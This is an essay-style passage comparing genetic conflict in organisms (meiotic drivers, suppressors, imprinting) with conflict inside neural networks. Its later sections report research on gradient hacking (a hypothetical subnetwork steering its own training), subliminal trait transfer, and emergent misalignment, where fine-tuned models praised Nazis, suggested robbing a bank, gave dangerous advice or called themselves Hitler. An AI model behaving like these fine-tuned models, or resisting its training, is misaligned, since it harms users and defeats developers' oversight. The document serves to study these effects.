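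All these cases concern the sex ratio, which is probably the trait most favourable to the theory. A suppressor's advantage grows as a driving X makes males scarcer, but a gene that made an animal slightly too impatient would not trigger this feedback. Scott and West claim only that a relative lack of distortion will be the most common outcome, and that their model explains how selection maintains adaptations, not how they first arise.

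Scott and West also leave out selfish elements that can spread without altering a trait. Their example is *Segregation Distorter* (*SD*), a group of linked genes in *D. melanogaster* that kills sperm carrying a target sequence on the matching chromosome. Selection on both *SD* and the rest of the genome favours reducing any harm *SD* does to the fly, so Scott and West see no lasting disagreement over traits.

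This exclusion is too generous if the question is whether the fly is an agent. The male's body kills the sperm, and this killing evolved because it benefits *SD*. *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter* also reports that parents with *SD* had less fit offspring in some crosses, whether or not the offspring inherited it. But the rest of the genome does respond. Flies could resist *SD* by losing the target sequence or by evolving suppressors elsewhere. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 strains and found that suppressors, rather than loss of the target, were the common defence. Leigh's argument thus seems to hold for at least one driver that Scott and West set aside.

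### Conflicts that suppression does not end

In theory, a driver should either spread to every member of a species or disappear after suppression, but Price and colleagues point out that some have stayed at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

Suppression can also be selfish. In fission yeast, the driver *wtf13* makes a poison that kills spores lacking its antidote. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver* describes an allele, *wtf18-2*, that imitates the antidote but protects only the spores that inherit it. Suppose a cell has one copy of each on different chromosomes and the poison is fully effective. Half the spores inherit *wtf13* and survive. Half of the rest inherit *wtf18-2* and also survive. The yeast benefits because three quarters of its spores live instead of half, but two thirds of the survivors carry *wtf18-2*, more than the half expected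 under Mendel's law. *Nmy*, by contrast, protects all of a male fly's sperm, including those that do not inherit it.

An organism's way of life can remove the pressure for suppression. In Okasha's hypothetical case, a gene makes a mother mouse kill pups that lack it. Suppose she can feed only four pups and gives birth to eight, four of which carry the gene. Normally, two carriers and two non-carriers would survive. If she kills the non-carriers at birth, all four carriers survive. This doubles the gene's surviving copies, but the mother still raises four young, and a gene on another chromosome is still in two of them on average. Because no other gene loses anything, selection does not favor a suppressor.

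Schenkel, Patten and Ågren, in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, analyse real elements of this kind, along with sperm-killers and *Wolbachia*-style elements that sabotage crosses between infected males and uninfected females. They conclude that more extreme selfishness can evolve where the victims would have competed for a limited number of places anyway. Such a trait violates Okasha's condition without making the organism much less fit, so measuring only fitness would miss it.

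Centromeres may be the site of an endless conflict. A centromere is the part of a chromosome that the cell's machinery attaches to when it pulls chromosomes apart. Like a B chromosome, a centromere can spread if it gets into the egg more than half the time. Many biologists suspect this is why centromere DNA and the proteins that bind it evolve quickly, although every cell division depends on them. A changed protein could restore fair meiosis, but only until a new variant of the DNA gained an advantage.

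Rapid change of this kind, like that of the *Dox* family in sperm development, can make hybrids sterile because one parent's suppressors do not match the other's drivers. Scott and West cite hybrids as evidence that distorters are usually under control, which is true of the parents. Hybrid sterility shows how much the parents' health depends on suppressors, but not that either parent's foraging or courtship evolved to serve anything other than that parent's fitness.

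### When conflict overshoots

Scott and West's suppressor switches the distorter off, so the trait returns exactly to the organism's optimum. The outcome is different if each side can only push the trait towards its own optimum. In *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, Rautiala and Gardner (2023) adapt a model of Fisher's in which a mutation moves the organism at random and spreads if it lands nearer the optimum. They give some mutations one optimum and the rest another.

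Suppose an animal weighs 11 grams, but one group of its genes does best if it weighs 10 and another if it weighs 12. A mutation in the second group that raises the weight to 12.9 can spread, because 12.9 is 0.9 from 12 and 11 was 1 away. A mutation in the first group can then take the weight to 7.2, which is 2.8 from 10 instead of 2.9. The second group can then take it to 16.7. Each mutation benefits the group it occurs in, yet both groups would now do better at any weight between 10 and 12. Rautiala and Gardner show that if all mutations are equally likely, the next one to spread is at least as likely to land outside the range between the two groups' optima as inside it.

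Conflict also damages uncontested traits. If each mutation alters several traits at once, a mutation can spread because it improves the contested trait for one group of genes, even though it harms another trait. When mutations affect two or more traits, the average organism ends up farther from each group's optimum than the two optima are from each other. Each group would therefore do better in the long run if the organism were at the other group's optimum. Selection cannot produce this outcome, because a group that gave up control would immediately do worse.

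If each mutation affects only one trait, the body avoids most of this. The contested trait keeps fluctuating, but the other traits reach their optima and stay there. Rautiala and Gardner suggest that this modularity made it easier for cells to combine into organisms and organisms into colonies.

These results are probably a worst case, because they rest on the assumptions that large changes are as likely as small ones and, in the main examples, that the two sides are equally powerful. If one side supplied only a small fraction of the mutations, the trait would spend most of its time near the other side's optimum, which agrees with Scott and West. The contrast between the models is one to look for in real conflicts. Silencing a driver's RNA, as *Nmy* does, ends the distortion, but when a growth factor and a growth suppressor escalate against each other, the fetus is left dependent on the balance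 between them.

Disease makes that dependence visible. Rautiala and Gardner report that researchers have linked conflict to growth disorders, infertility and childhood cancers. According to Publishers Weekly, contributors to the volume on the paradox of the organism argue that understanding the conflict between mother and fetus can help doctors manage pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Such disorders do not show that the healthy trait differs from what it would be without conflict.

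### Organisms as agents, ecosystems or compromises

Patten and colleagues divide selfish elements into those that distort transmission and those that distort traits, and note that some don't fit the Price equation's division into selection within and between organisms. An imprinted growth gene is a likely example, since it has no advantage in selection within the organism. Patten and colleagues think organisms can still be the main agents, for three reasons. A selfish element's own strategy often limits it, as sperm-killing limits the *t* haplotype when females mate with several males. The element also needs its carrier to reproduce, so its interests partly coincide with the organism's. And organisms have means of enforcement, such as suppressors.

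Patten's own chapter in the 2025 volume covers internal conflicts that organisms can live with, and Philippe Huneman's covers organisms as ecosystems as well as agents. On the ecosystem view, according to the publisher's description, the components of an organism are in "a continuous arms race". Ecologists don't ask what a pond is trying to do, because its features result from what its inhabitants do to one another. The comparison suits transposons, *Wolbachia* and B chromosomes, which multiply or spread by routes of their own. It suits ordinary genes badly because nearly all of an animal's genes reach the next generation through the same few eggs or sperm, whereas the fish in a pond can thrive while the frogs die out.

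The amount of internal conflict also depends on what counts as part of the organism. Ellen Clarke and Will Morgan's chapter connects the paradox with an ancient Greek puzzle about whether a thing remains the same when its parts change. If *Wolbachia* is part of the butterfly whose sons it kills, the conflict is internal, but if it is a parasite, her own genes may be in complete agreement.

Patten argues in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality* that severe enough conflict could turn an organism from an individual into a compromise among "competing sub-agents". He measures this danger by fitness unity, which reflects how much harm internal conflict could do, and trait unity, which reflects how far apart the best strategies of the parts are.

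The sperm-killing X shows why one number would not be enough. It does best when a male has only daughters, while genes on his other chromosomes do best when he has both sons and daughters, so trait unity is low. But as long as the sexes are equally common in the population, a father of 100 daughters has as many grandchildren as a father of 50 sons and 50 daughters. If he has enough sperm, the conflict hardly reduces his number of grandchildren until females begin to outnumber males.

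Even the male wasp with PSR falls short of a reversion, because most of his traits evolved for ordinary reproduction.

### Three standards of tolerance

Okasha requires an organism to have "sufficient" unity to be treated as an agent. Biologists could decide what is sufficient by setting one limit on internal conflict for the whole organism, by judging each trait separately, or by accepting the agent description wherever its predictions are correct. They can test these standards on a fruit fly's search for food and the sex ratio of its offspring.

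Suppose a biologist treats an organism as an agent only if conflict costs it less than a tenth of its fitness. While driving X chromosomes are rare, the male in the example above meets this limit, so the biologist can say that he is trying to have only daughters, which is false. Once there are two females for every male, he has a third fewer grandchildren than an ordinary male and no longer meets it. The biologist then cannot say that the male flies towards rotting fruit because he wants to eat, although his foraging has not changed. A limit applied to the whole organism treats both traits the same way, so it is always wrong about one of them.

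A limit on internal conflict is more useful for deciding which units to count as individuals than for explaining why a particular trait evolved. Clarke (2013) defines biological individuals by mechanisms that police conflict and mark off one individual from another, and allows that these work to a greater or lesser degree. In another paper, Clarke sets out to construct a quantitative measure of individuality, because a biologist who picks the wrong unit will measure fitness wrongly. That is a good reason to measure the unity of an aphid clone.

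Judging each trait separately gives the right answers for the fly. A gene on any of his chromosomes leaves more copies if he finds food faster, and his mitochondrial genes lose nothing, so biologists can explain the search by his own goals. They can't explain his offspring's sex ratio this way, because the X does best with a different ratio from the rest of the genome. This trait-by-trait comparison is in effect Gardner and Úbeda's test for conflict. *Contextual organismality* similarly makes an entity's status as an organism depend on the context and the trait.

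Whether an organism can be treated as a single agent depends on how narrowly the trait is described. A fly's genes are not in conflict over finding food, but they can be over sharing it with the mother's other offspring, because a male's X-linked genes can favour more sharing than his other genes do. If Rautiala and Gardner are right that conflict over one trait can spill over into others, conflict over growth could make even the search for food less efficient. The search would still have evolved for the fly's benefit, so the agent view would still explain it, but it might not be optimal.

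Predictive success, which Gardner prefers, is the easiest standard to apply. Models of foraging meet it, as do models of the sex ratio in many wild populations of *D. simulans*, where broods have nearly equal numbers of sons and daughters. But the prediction succeeds whether the flies have no drivers or have several that suppressors keep inactive, and only in the second case would removing one gene leave a male without sons. Averages can also hide active drivers. If a tenth of males father only daughters and the rest have equal broods, 55 per cent of all offspring are female, which researchers could easily mistake for chance in a small study.

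The trait-by-trait standard is the best of the three for deciding when to explain a trait by the organism's goals. Prediction serves as a quick first check, since a failed prediction shows where to look for conflict, although a successful one does not rule it out. The drawback of the trait-by-trait standard is that "the organism is an agent" becomes a summary of many separate judgments about individual traits.

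### Why there is no agreed figure

Biologists have no agreed estimate of the share of traits that conflict affects. Scott and West's figures for cabals give the share of genes that could gain from a distortion. This need not match the share of traits affected, because a single driving gene can change the sex ratio of a whole brood, while a large group of genes may never produce a distorter.

To measure the share of traits subject to conflict, researchers would first have to choose a list of traits without regard to known conflicts. Most published cases come from places where conflict is easy to see, such as sex ratios and sperm counts, and nobody would notice a suppressed distorter of sleep or appetite without looking for it. For each trait, they would estimate the best value separately for autosomal, X-linked, mitochondrial, maternal and paternal genes. That requires measuring how the trait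 affects the organism's relatives, which researchers have rarely done even for imprinted genes in mice. They would also have to remove suppressors, by deleting them or by crossing long-separated populations in both directions, and record which traits change and how much reproduction falls.

The result would still depend on how the researchers divide an animal into traits. Suppose one laboratory lists 20 traits for a fly, and a driver affects only sperm production, or 5 per cent of them. If another laboratory lists sperm number, sperm shape, brood size and sex ratio separately, the same driver affects 4 traits out of 23, or 17 per cent. *Contextual organismality* describes a common measure of conflict as elusive and calls fitness the only currency that all such systems share. Weighting each trait by the loss of fitness from the driver's effect on it would remove the counting problem, but would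 give almost no weight to the sperm-killing X while that chromosome is rare.

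## Does a shared training signal give a neural network one purpose?

Genes in one animal can conflict because they reach later generations by different routes or because they are related differently to the animal's kin. An artificial neural network seems to avoid such conflict, because training adjusts all its parts according to a single number. If that is enough for unity of purpose, a network could meet Okasha's condition more fully than any animal.

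A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the next word or part of a word. Training uses the loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. A computer runs the network on some examples, calculates the loss, and then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times.

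### One loss for every weight

Nothing in this process corresponds to selection within an organism. The driving allele D spreads by taking places in the gametes that would otherwise go to its partner, d. No other weight competes for a weight's place in the network, and weights are not copied during training. Each step adjusts the weights' values but leaves the same weights in the same positions, so no weight can become more common by making the others work worse. If a weight's value raises the loss, the next step changes it. Developers who copy a finished network copy all its weights together.

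A network therefore resembles a group with repressed competition, where no member can gain at another's expense. This is only an analogy, because Gardner and Grafen's proof concerns selection among rival variants, whereas training adjusts a single network.

Parts of a neural network can oppose each other without being in conflict. For example, consider a network with two weights whose output is *a* + *b*. The desired output is 1, and the loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)². If *a* starts at 2 and *b* at 0, the output is 2 and the loss is 1. The gradient for each weight is 2(*a* + *b* − 1) = 2, so a training step of size 0.25 lowers each weight by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The weights now have opposite signs, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, but the output is 1 and the loss is zero.

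The two weights now push the output in opposite directions, but by Gardner and Úbeda's test they are not in conflict, just as the two mutations that fine-tuned an animal's body weight were not. Both weights changed because the change lowered the same loss, and if either had full control of the output, the best output for it would be 1. A researcher who saw only the finished network might think that *b* was suppressing *a*. Removing *b* would raise the loss from 0 to 0.25.

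A shared loss does not guarantee that training works. With a step size of 0.5, training lowers each weight by 1, so the output falls from 2 to 0, overshooting the target of 1, and the loss is still 1. The next step raises each weight by 1, which returns the network to its starting point. Lowering only one weight by 1 would have reduced the loss to 0. Poor performance is therefore not evidence of conflict.

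The unity that comes from a shared training signal also doesn't show what a network is trying to do when somebody uses it. "The weights serve to lower the loss" is shorthand for how they got their values, just as a worker bee's "goal" is shorthand for why her behaviour evolved.

### Components that cancel one another

Large language models contain parts that oppose each other much as *a* and *b* do. Some of these parts are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads raise the probability of names that have already appeared, while others lower the probability of the repeated name, John, which leaves Mary as the answer.

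*Copy Suppression* (2023) offers a possible explanation for such heads. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have been used, so some heads may learn early in training to copy them indiscriminately, and others may then form to correct the excess copying. Without the correction, a model might continue "All's fair in love and" with "love". As with traits in biology, the reason a head formed may differ from the main way it lowers the loss in the finished model.

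Researchers can check the order of events by examining copies of a model saved during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this with Pythia, a family of small open models. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name to the correct one. The 160-million-weight model chose correctly only 32 per cent of the time after 2,000 training steps, worse than guessing. Yet its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

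Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of copying heads. When they replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the correct name. At step 2,000, the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second mention of that name. A thousand steps later it gave 85 per cent. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model raised accuracy from 32 to 69 per cent.

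The order of events resembles the spread of a driver followed by its suppressor. The finished model also depends on its suppressing head, somewhat as a *D. simulans* male with *Dox* depends on *Nmy*. Replacing the head's output weakened the model's preference for the correct name by more than two thirds. But the copying heads did not gain by harming the network. Training adjusted them to lower the loss over all the text, and copying probably lowered it enough elsewhere to outweigh the errors on these sentences.

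That last step is an inference. Dahiya and Blondin do not explain why copying develops first, and their detailed account covers only three small models on one artificial task. They found related reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo but did not establish that the same mechanism caused them.

Removing a suppressing part is harmful in both the fly and the language model, so removal cannot show whether the part evolved, or formed in training, through conflict. To find out, researchers need to know what originally favoured each part.

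### Behaviour that the loss leaves open

The loss measures performance only on the training examples. Suppose the small network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and its output is *ax* + *by*. If both inputs and the target output are 1 in every training example, the loss depends only on the sum of *a* and *b*. Training that starts from *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 ends at 1.5 and −0.5, while training that starts from 0 and 0 ends at 0.5 and 0.5. Both networks have zero loss, but when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the first outputs 1.5 and the second outputs 0.5.

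Training adjusted every weight in both networks to lower the same loss, but this doesn't determine what either network does with the new input. A network can therefore be trained on one signal without behaving as if it had one purpose. Animals face a similar problem in surroundings their ancestors never met.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a version of this problem in the company's own models. Training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The rewards applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

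### Frozen weights and separate losses

A shared loss can unify only the weights that training changes, and developers often keep most of them fixed. One common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain. Training leaves a block of original weights, *W*₀, frozen and learns an addition to it, so that the block in use becomes

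*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

*B* and *A* are small tables of new weights, *α* scales the addition, and the rank *r* limits the number of independent directions in which the addition can change the block.

In the two-weight example, suppose that *a* is frozen at 2. Training can then change only *b*, which moves towards −1. Removing *b* afterwards restores the old output of 2, whereas removing it after training both weights leaves 1.5. The frozen weight keeps its value from earlier training and cannot adjust to *b*, unlike a genome, which can evolve a suppressor. But the frozen weight does not work against the new loss either, so freezing can leave parts that fit together badly without giving them opposed interests.

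Separate losses can do more damage. Suppose that training adjusts *a* to bring the output to 1 and *b* to bring the same output to 0, again with steps of 0.25:

| Training steps | *a*, *b* and output with a shared loss | *a*, *b* and output with separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |
| 1 | 1.5, −0.5, 1 | 1.5, −1, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5, −0.5, 1 | 1.75, −1.25, 0.5 |
| 101 | 1.5, −0.5, 1 | 26.5, −26, 0.5 |

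With a shared loss, the weights stop changing once the output is right. With separate losses, the output settles halfway between the two targets while the weights grow without limit, as the growth factor and its suppressor did in the fetus example. Removing *b* after 101 steps would change the output from 0.5 to 26.5. The case for treating a network as having one purpose therefore depends on how that particular network was trained.

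### Traits that return through the training data

A network's weights do not reproduce, but its behaviour can pass to other networks. Language models now write, filter and grade some of the text that developers use to train later models, so a trait that affects a model's output can reach a later model without anyone copying the weights.

GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins may have spread through its training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a verbal habit, the model produces it more often, and some of that output becomes training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data. Its account is plausible, but it reports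 no experiment that separates the effect of the recycled text from the effect of the original rewards.

Recycling a model's outputs as training data resembles drive only if a trait affects which outputs return to the data. Suppose that a tenth of a model's answers contain a verbal habit, that developers are twice as likely to keep those answers for training, and that each new model reproduces the habit as often as it appears in the training data. The share of answers with the habit rises from 10 per cent to 18, then 31, then 47 in three generations. If the habit doesn't affect which answers developers keep, its share stays at 10 per cent, however often they recycle the output.

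Filtering may not block this route. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that isn't just numbers in the right format. They then train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

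*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds subliminal learning in models that handle images as well as text, and says the original experiments also used computer code and written reasoning as training data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what developers intend) can also pass from teacher to student.

Researchers still debate how number sequences can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student model. One proposal is that the trait passes through the rare places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these places from the student's training eliminates the effect, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's preference that no human reader would notice.

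The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student whose weights could all change named cats as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, while a student trained with a rank-1 LoRA did so 87 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA and peaked at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak disappears when researchers choose the best step size for each rank, and that with 500,000 sequences the preference also passes strongly to a student whose weights can all change.

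The transfer can also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student model under the opening instruction "You are ChatGPT" on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. With that instruction, 98 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves, but only 1 per cent did with the model's usual instruction, which calls it Qwen. One-word answers can miss some of the transfer, however. Feng and colleagues found that students that failed to name the animal when asked sometimes mentioned it in everyday answers.

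Transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer without a shared base, which Cloud and colleagues had thought was necessary. A related method, in which teachers answer ordinary questions, passes preferences between different models more easily, probably because the wording of the answers contains faint clues that careful readers can often find.

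Subliminal learning shows that a trait can pass unseen from teacher to student, but this is not drive. The teacher's preference for owls does not make its number sequences more likely to enter the student's training data, because the researchers choose the teacher and the filter ignores the preference. None of the student's weights benefit from the preference either; it is a by-product of training them to predict the numbers better. The spread of the preference is therefore closer to the sterility of flies with uncontrolled P elements, which benefits nothing, than to the loss of Y-bearing sperm.

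Even if a habit made a model's outputs more likely to be reused as training data, it would not set the parts of one network against each other. Training would adjust all of the later model's weights to reduce the same loss, including the loss on examples that show the habit. Habits would compete with each other over several generations of models, and an explanation of why the latest model talks about goblins would have to include how developers chose the data.

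### A hypothesis about steering the gradient

A closer counterpart to a driving chromosome would be a part of a network that protected itself from training or steered training to its own benefit. AI safety researchers call this hypothetical behavior gradient hacking. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a gradient hacker as a harmful subnetwork that would steer the gradients of the larger network. The author tried to build simple examples by hand and failed, but acknowledges that he or she may have failed for lack of ingenuity.

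The gradient shows one reason for the difficulty. If we add a switch, *g*, to the small network, so that its output is *ga* + *b*, the gradient for *a* becomes 2*g*(*ga* + *b* − 1). When *g* is zero, training leaves *a* unchanged however large the error is, but *a* also has no effect on the output. A part that is switched off on every training example therefore gets no gradient and has no effect on the outputs for those examples. It could still affect the output on a new input that turned the switch on, but training would not have favoured what it did there.

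Training may also leave a part alone because much of the network depends on it and changing it would raise the loss. That part would be hard to change, but only because it serves the shared objective. If a whole model gave certain answers to keep its weights from changing, the conflict would be between the model and the people training it, and the model would be behaving more like a single agent.

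### Shared information and shared goals

A network could also be unified by how it works after training, whatever happened during training. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something like a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes read from and write to a small shared store of information. They identify this store by measuring which patterns of activity inside a model make it more likely, on average over many texts, to produce a particular word later.

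These patterns are a small part of the model's activity. A model can still write fluently when they are suppressed, but it performs poorly on more complex reasoning. They also interact with the model's weights more broadly than other patterns do, which fits the idea that many circuits share a common format. The method is incomplete because it can name only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and because well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace.

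A common store of information helps parts coordinate, but it does not give them the same goal. Hormones in a fetus's blood carry signals throughout its body, yet its maternal and paternal genes can favour different amounts of the same growth factor. A neural network could therefore have a shared workspace whether its parts served one aim or several.

The workspace can also hold aims that a model's answers do not reveal. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the workspace of a model trained to write malicious code, even on prompts where the model's visible behaviour seemed normal. A researcher can learn from this what information the model is using at that moment, but would need to compare its choices across many different situations to find out whether one aim governs its behaviour.

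Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but did not train it to act on them. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Removing a set of ethics-related concepts from its workspace raised its score on a test of deception from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the improvement. Concepts in the workspace can thus influence behaviour beyond the situation in which training introduced them, as a lasting goal would have to. The rest of the improvement depended on other concepts or on parts of the network that this method does not detect.

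## Conflicting training objectives and personas compared with parental conflict

Training may adjust all of a network's weights to reduce the same loss, but developers usually combine several demands in that loss. They want a language model to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests, and two of these demands can require different answers to the same question. The closest biological parallel is a fetus whose maternal and paternal genes favour different birth weights, because there too the two sides conflict although neither can displace the other.

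### Objectives trained together or in turn

Suppose developers train a network with a single output, *x*, on two objectives at once, with losses (*x* − 1)² and (*x* + 1)². Training lowers the sum, 2*x*² + 2, which is smallest at *x* = 0, where each objective has a loss of 1. This is a compromise, much as selection on an unimprinted growth gene averages maternal and paternal interests and arrives at the organism's optimum. If developers count the first objective three times, the compromise shifts to *x* = 0.5.

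This compromise assumes that the network has no signal for which objective an example belongs to. Suppose instead that the output is *b* + *cs*, where *s* is 1 for requests about code and 0 for all others. If the desired output is 0 for code and 1 elsewhere, training on both kinds of request together can reach *b* = 1 and *c* = −1, which satisfies both objectives completely.

Training on conflicting objectives one after another can have a different result. The table starts with a network already trained to output 1 everywhere. Developers then train it to output 0, using only examples about code and steps of 0.25.

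| | *b* | *c* | Output for code | Output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the later training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After it, with *b* frozen | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| After it, with both weights free | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Freezing *b* means the later training can change only *c*, the weight that acts on code, so both objectives survive. If both weights can change, the later training also alters the output elsewhere, because the code examples don't favour changing *c* over *b*. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a behaviour learned in one context spreads to others.

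### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear on the standard tests when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

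*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when they trained a model by rewarding inaccurate answers, even though a reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

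They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many separate patterns, called features. From 2.1 million features they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then tested each by steering, or adding the feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it. Adding one feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. They named this feature the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

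One explanation for why fine-tuning a model on bad advice also changes its other behavior is that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that lowers the loss, and this strengthens their other habits too. Chen and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, reported similar patterns in 2025 for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy (flattering the user). Marks, Lindsey and Olah write in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that instructions and training data can strengthen or weaken the same pattern.

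Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the result to four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

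However, fine-tuning strengthens a mixture of features rather than switching the model to one hidden character. Wang and colleagues found that the mixture differed between sets of bad advice. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce errors. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. The activity a question caused in the model before fine-tuning partly predicted the model's score on it afterwards, so what the model learned earlier affects how fine-tuning generalizes.

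### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Wang and colleagues removed nearly all misalignment of this kind with only about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that standard tests were missing some of it. They asked fine-tuned models eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure-code training data.

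| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% helpful chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% helpful chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 helpful chats | near zero | 0.41% |

Training on the mixture produced a model that behaved well in most contexts and badly near the cue, like the network with the signal *s*, rather than one that was mildly misaligned throughout. Training on each kind of data in turn left much less of the bad behaviour. This is the opposite of what one would expect if joint training always led to compromise and successive training always kept objectives apart. The comparison is loose because the models saw different amounts of each kind of data, but whether a model can tell the contexts apart seems to matter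 at least as much as the order of training.

The cue can be only loosely related to the original examples. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

Some developers try to prevent the spread with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. The idea is that a model which writes insecure code on request gives no sign of a malicious character. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on 90 training examples that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the 90 examples. After training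 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine out of ten models rarely or never did so. But they did so nearly every time when the instruction was given again, and sometimes even when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

*ContextLift* (2026) describes narrowing the cue by adding safety examples that carry context sentences from the training data, so those sentences no longer predict bad behaviour. The models still gave bad advice on the subject of their training in 93 to 99 per cent of answers, but stopped giving it in contexts that merely resembled the training data. Repeating the safety examples without the context sentences left 22 to 59 per cent of the cued answers misaligned.

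Harmless data can cause a similar problem. According to *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), a model can carry a behaviour that is right in one context into another context where it is harmful, because questions from the two contexts produce similar activity inside the model.

### Two answers to one problem

The fish recipes and the road trip bring out different behaviours at different times, whereas maternal and paternal genes in a fetus act on the same growth at once. The nearest counterpart is an episode in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report published with the model. During training, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", blamed a demon, derived 24 again and gave 48 as its final answer.

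The correct answer was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. According to Anthropic, the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning. Its researchers traced the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. Anthropic calls such episodes "answer thrashing" and says it often saw them where the answer key was wrong but did not see them in ordinary pilot use.

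A memorised answer and a general ability to do algebra are enough to explain the oscillation, so the distressed language need not mean that two agents were fighting over the answer. The card reports that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in these episodes, but the same feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress.

Marks and colleagues describe a simpler case. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, and compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. The bias affects the answer without having an aim.

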